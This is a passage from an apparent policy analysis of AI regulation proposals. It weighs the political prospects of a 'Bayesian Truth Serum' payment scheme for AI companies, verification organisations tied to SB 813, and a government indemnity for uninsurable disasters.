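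The Bayesian Truth Serum is also hard to explain. Edly-Allen could defend audits in one sentence by saying that the state needs "outside reporting rather than reporting from within". A sponsor of Trout's scheme would have to explain to voters why the government was paying AI companies for their opinions and why it used a logarithm to calculate the payments.

A sponsor might manage this with help. The proposal for verification organisations had help from Fathom, which wrote model legislation and backed SB 813, and legislators in several states took up the idea. No comparable organisation seems to have drafted a bill for truth-telling payments. Trout has moved on to insurance, and the companies that would pay the fees have no reason to lobby for them.

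The scheme's government indemnity for uninsurable disasters has already met resistance. California's legislators removed a much milder legal protection from SB 813, and OpenAI disowned the liability shield in Illinois. A sponsor would probably have to give up the indemnity, and developers would then have even less reason to accept the fees. No legislature appears to have voted on the fees or the payments for honesty, so neither has met the same resistance.
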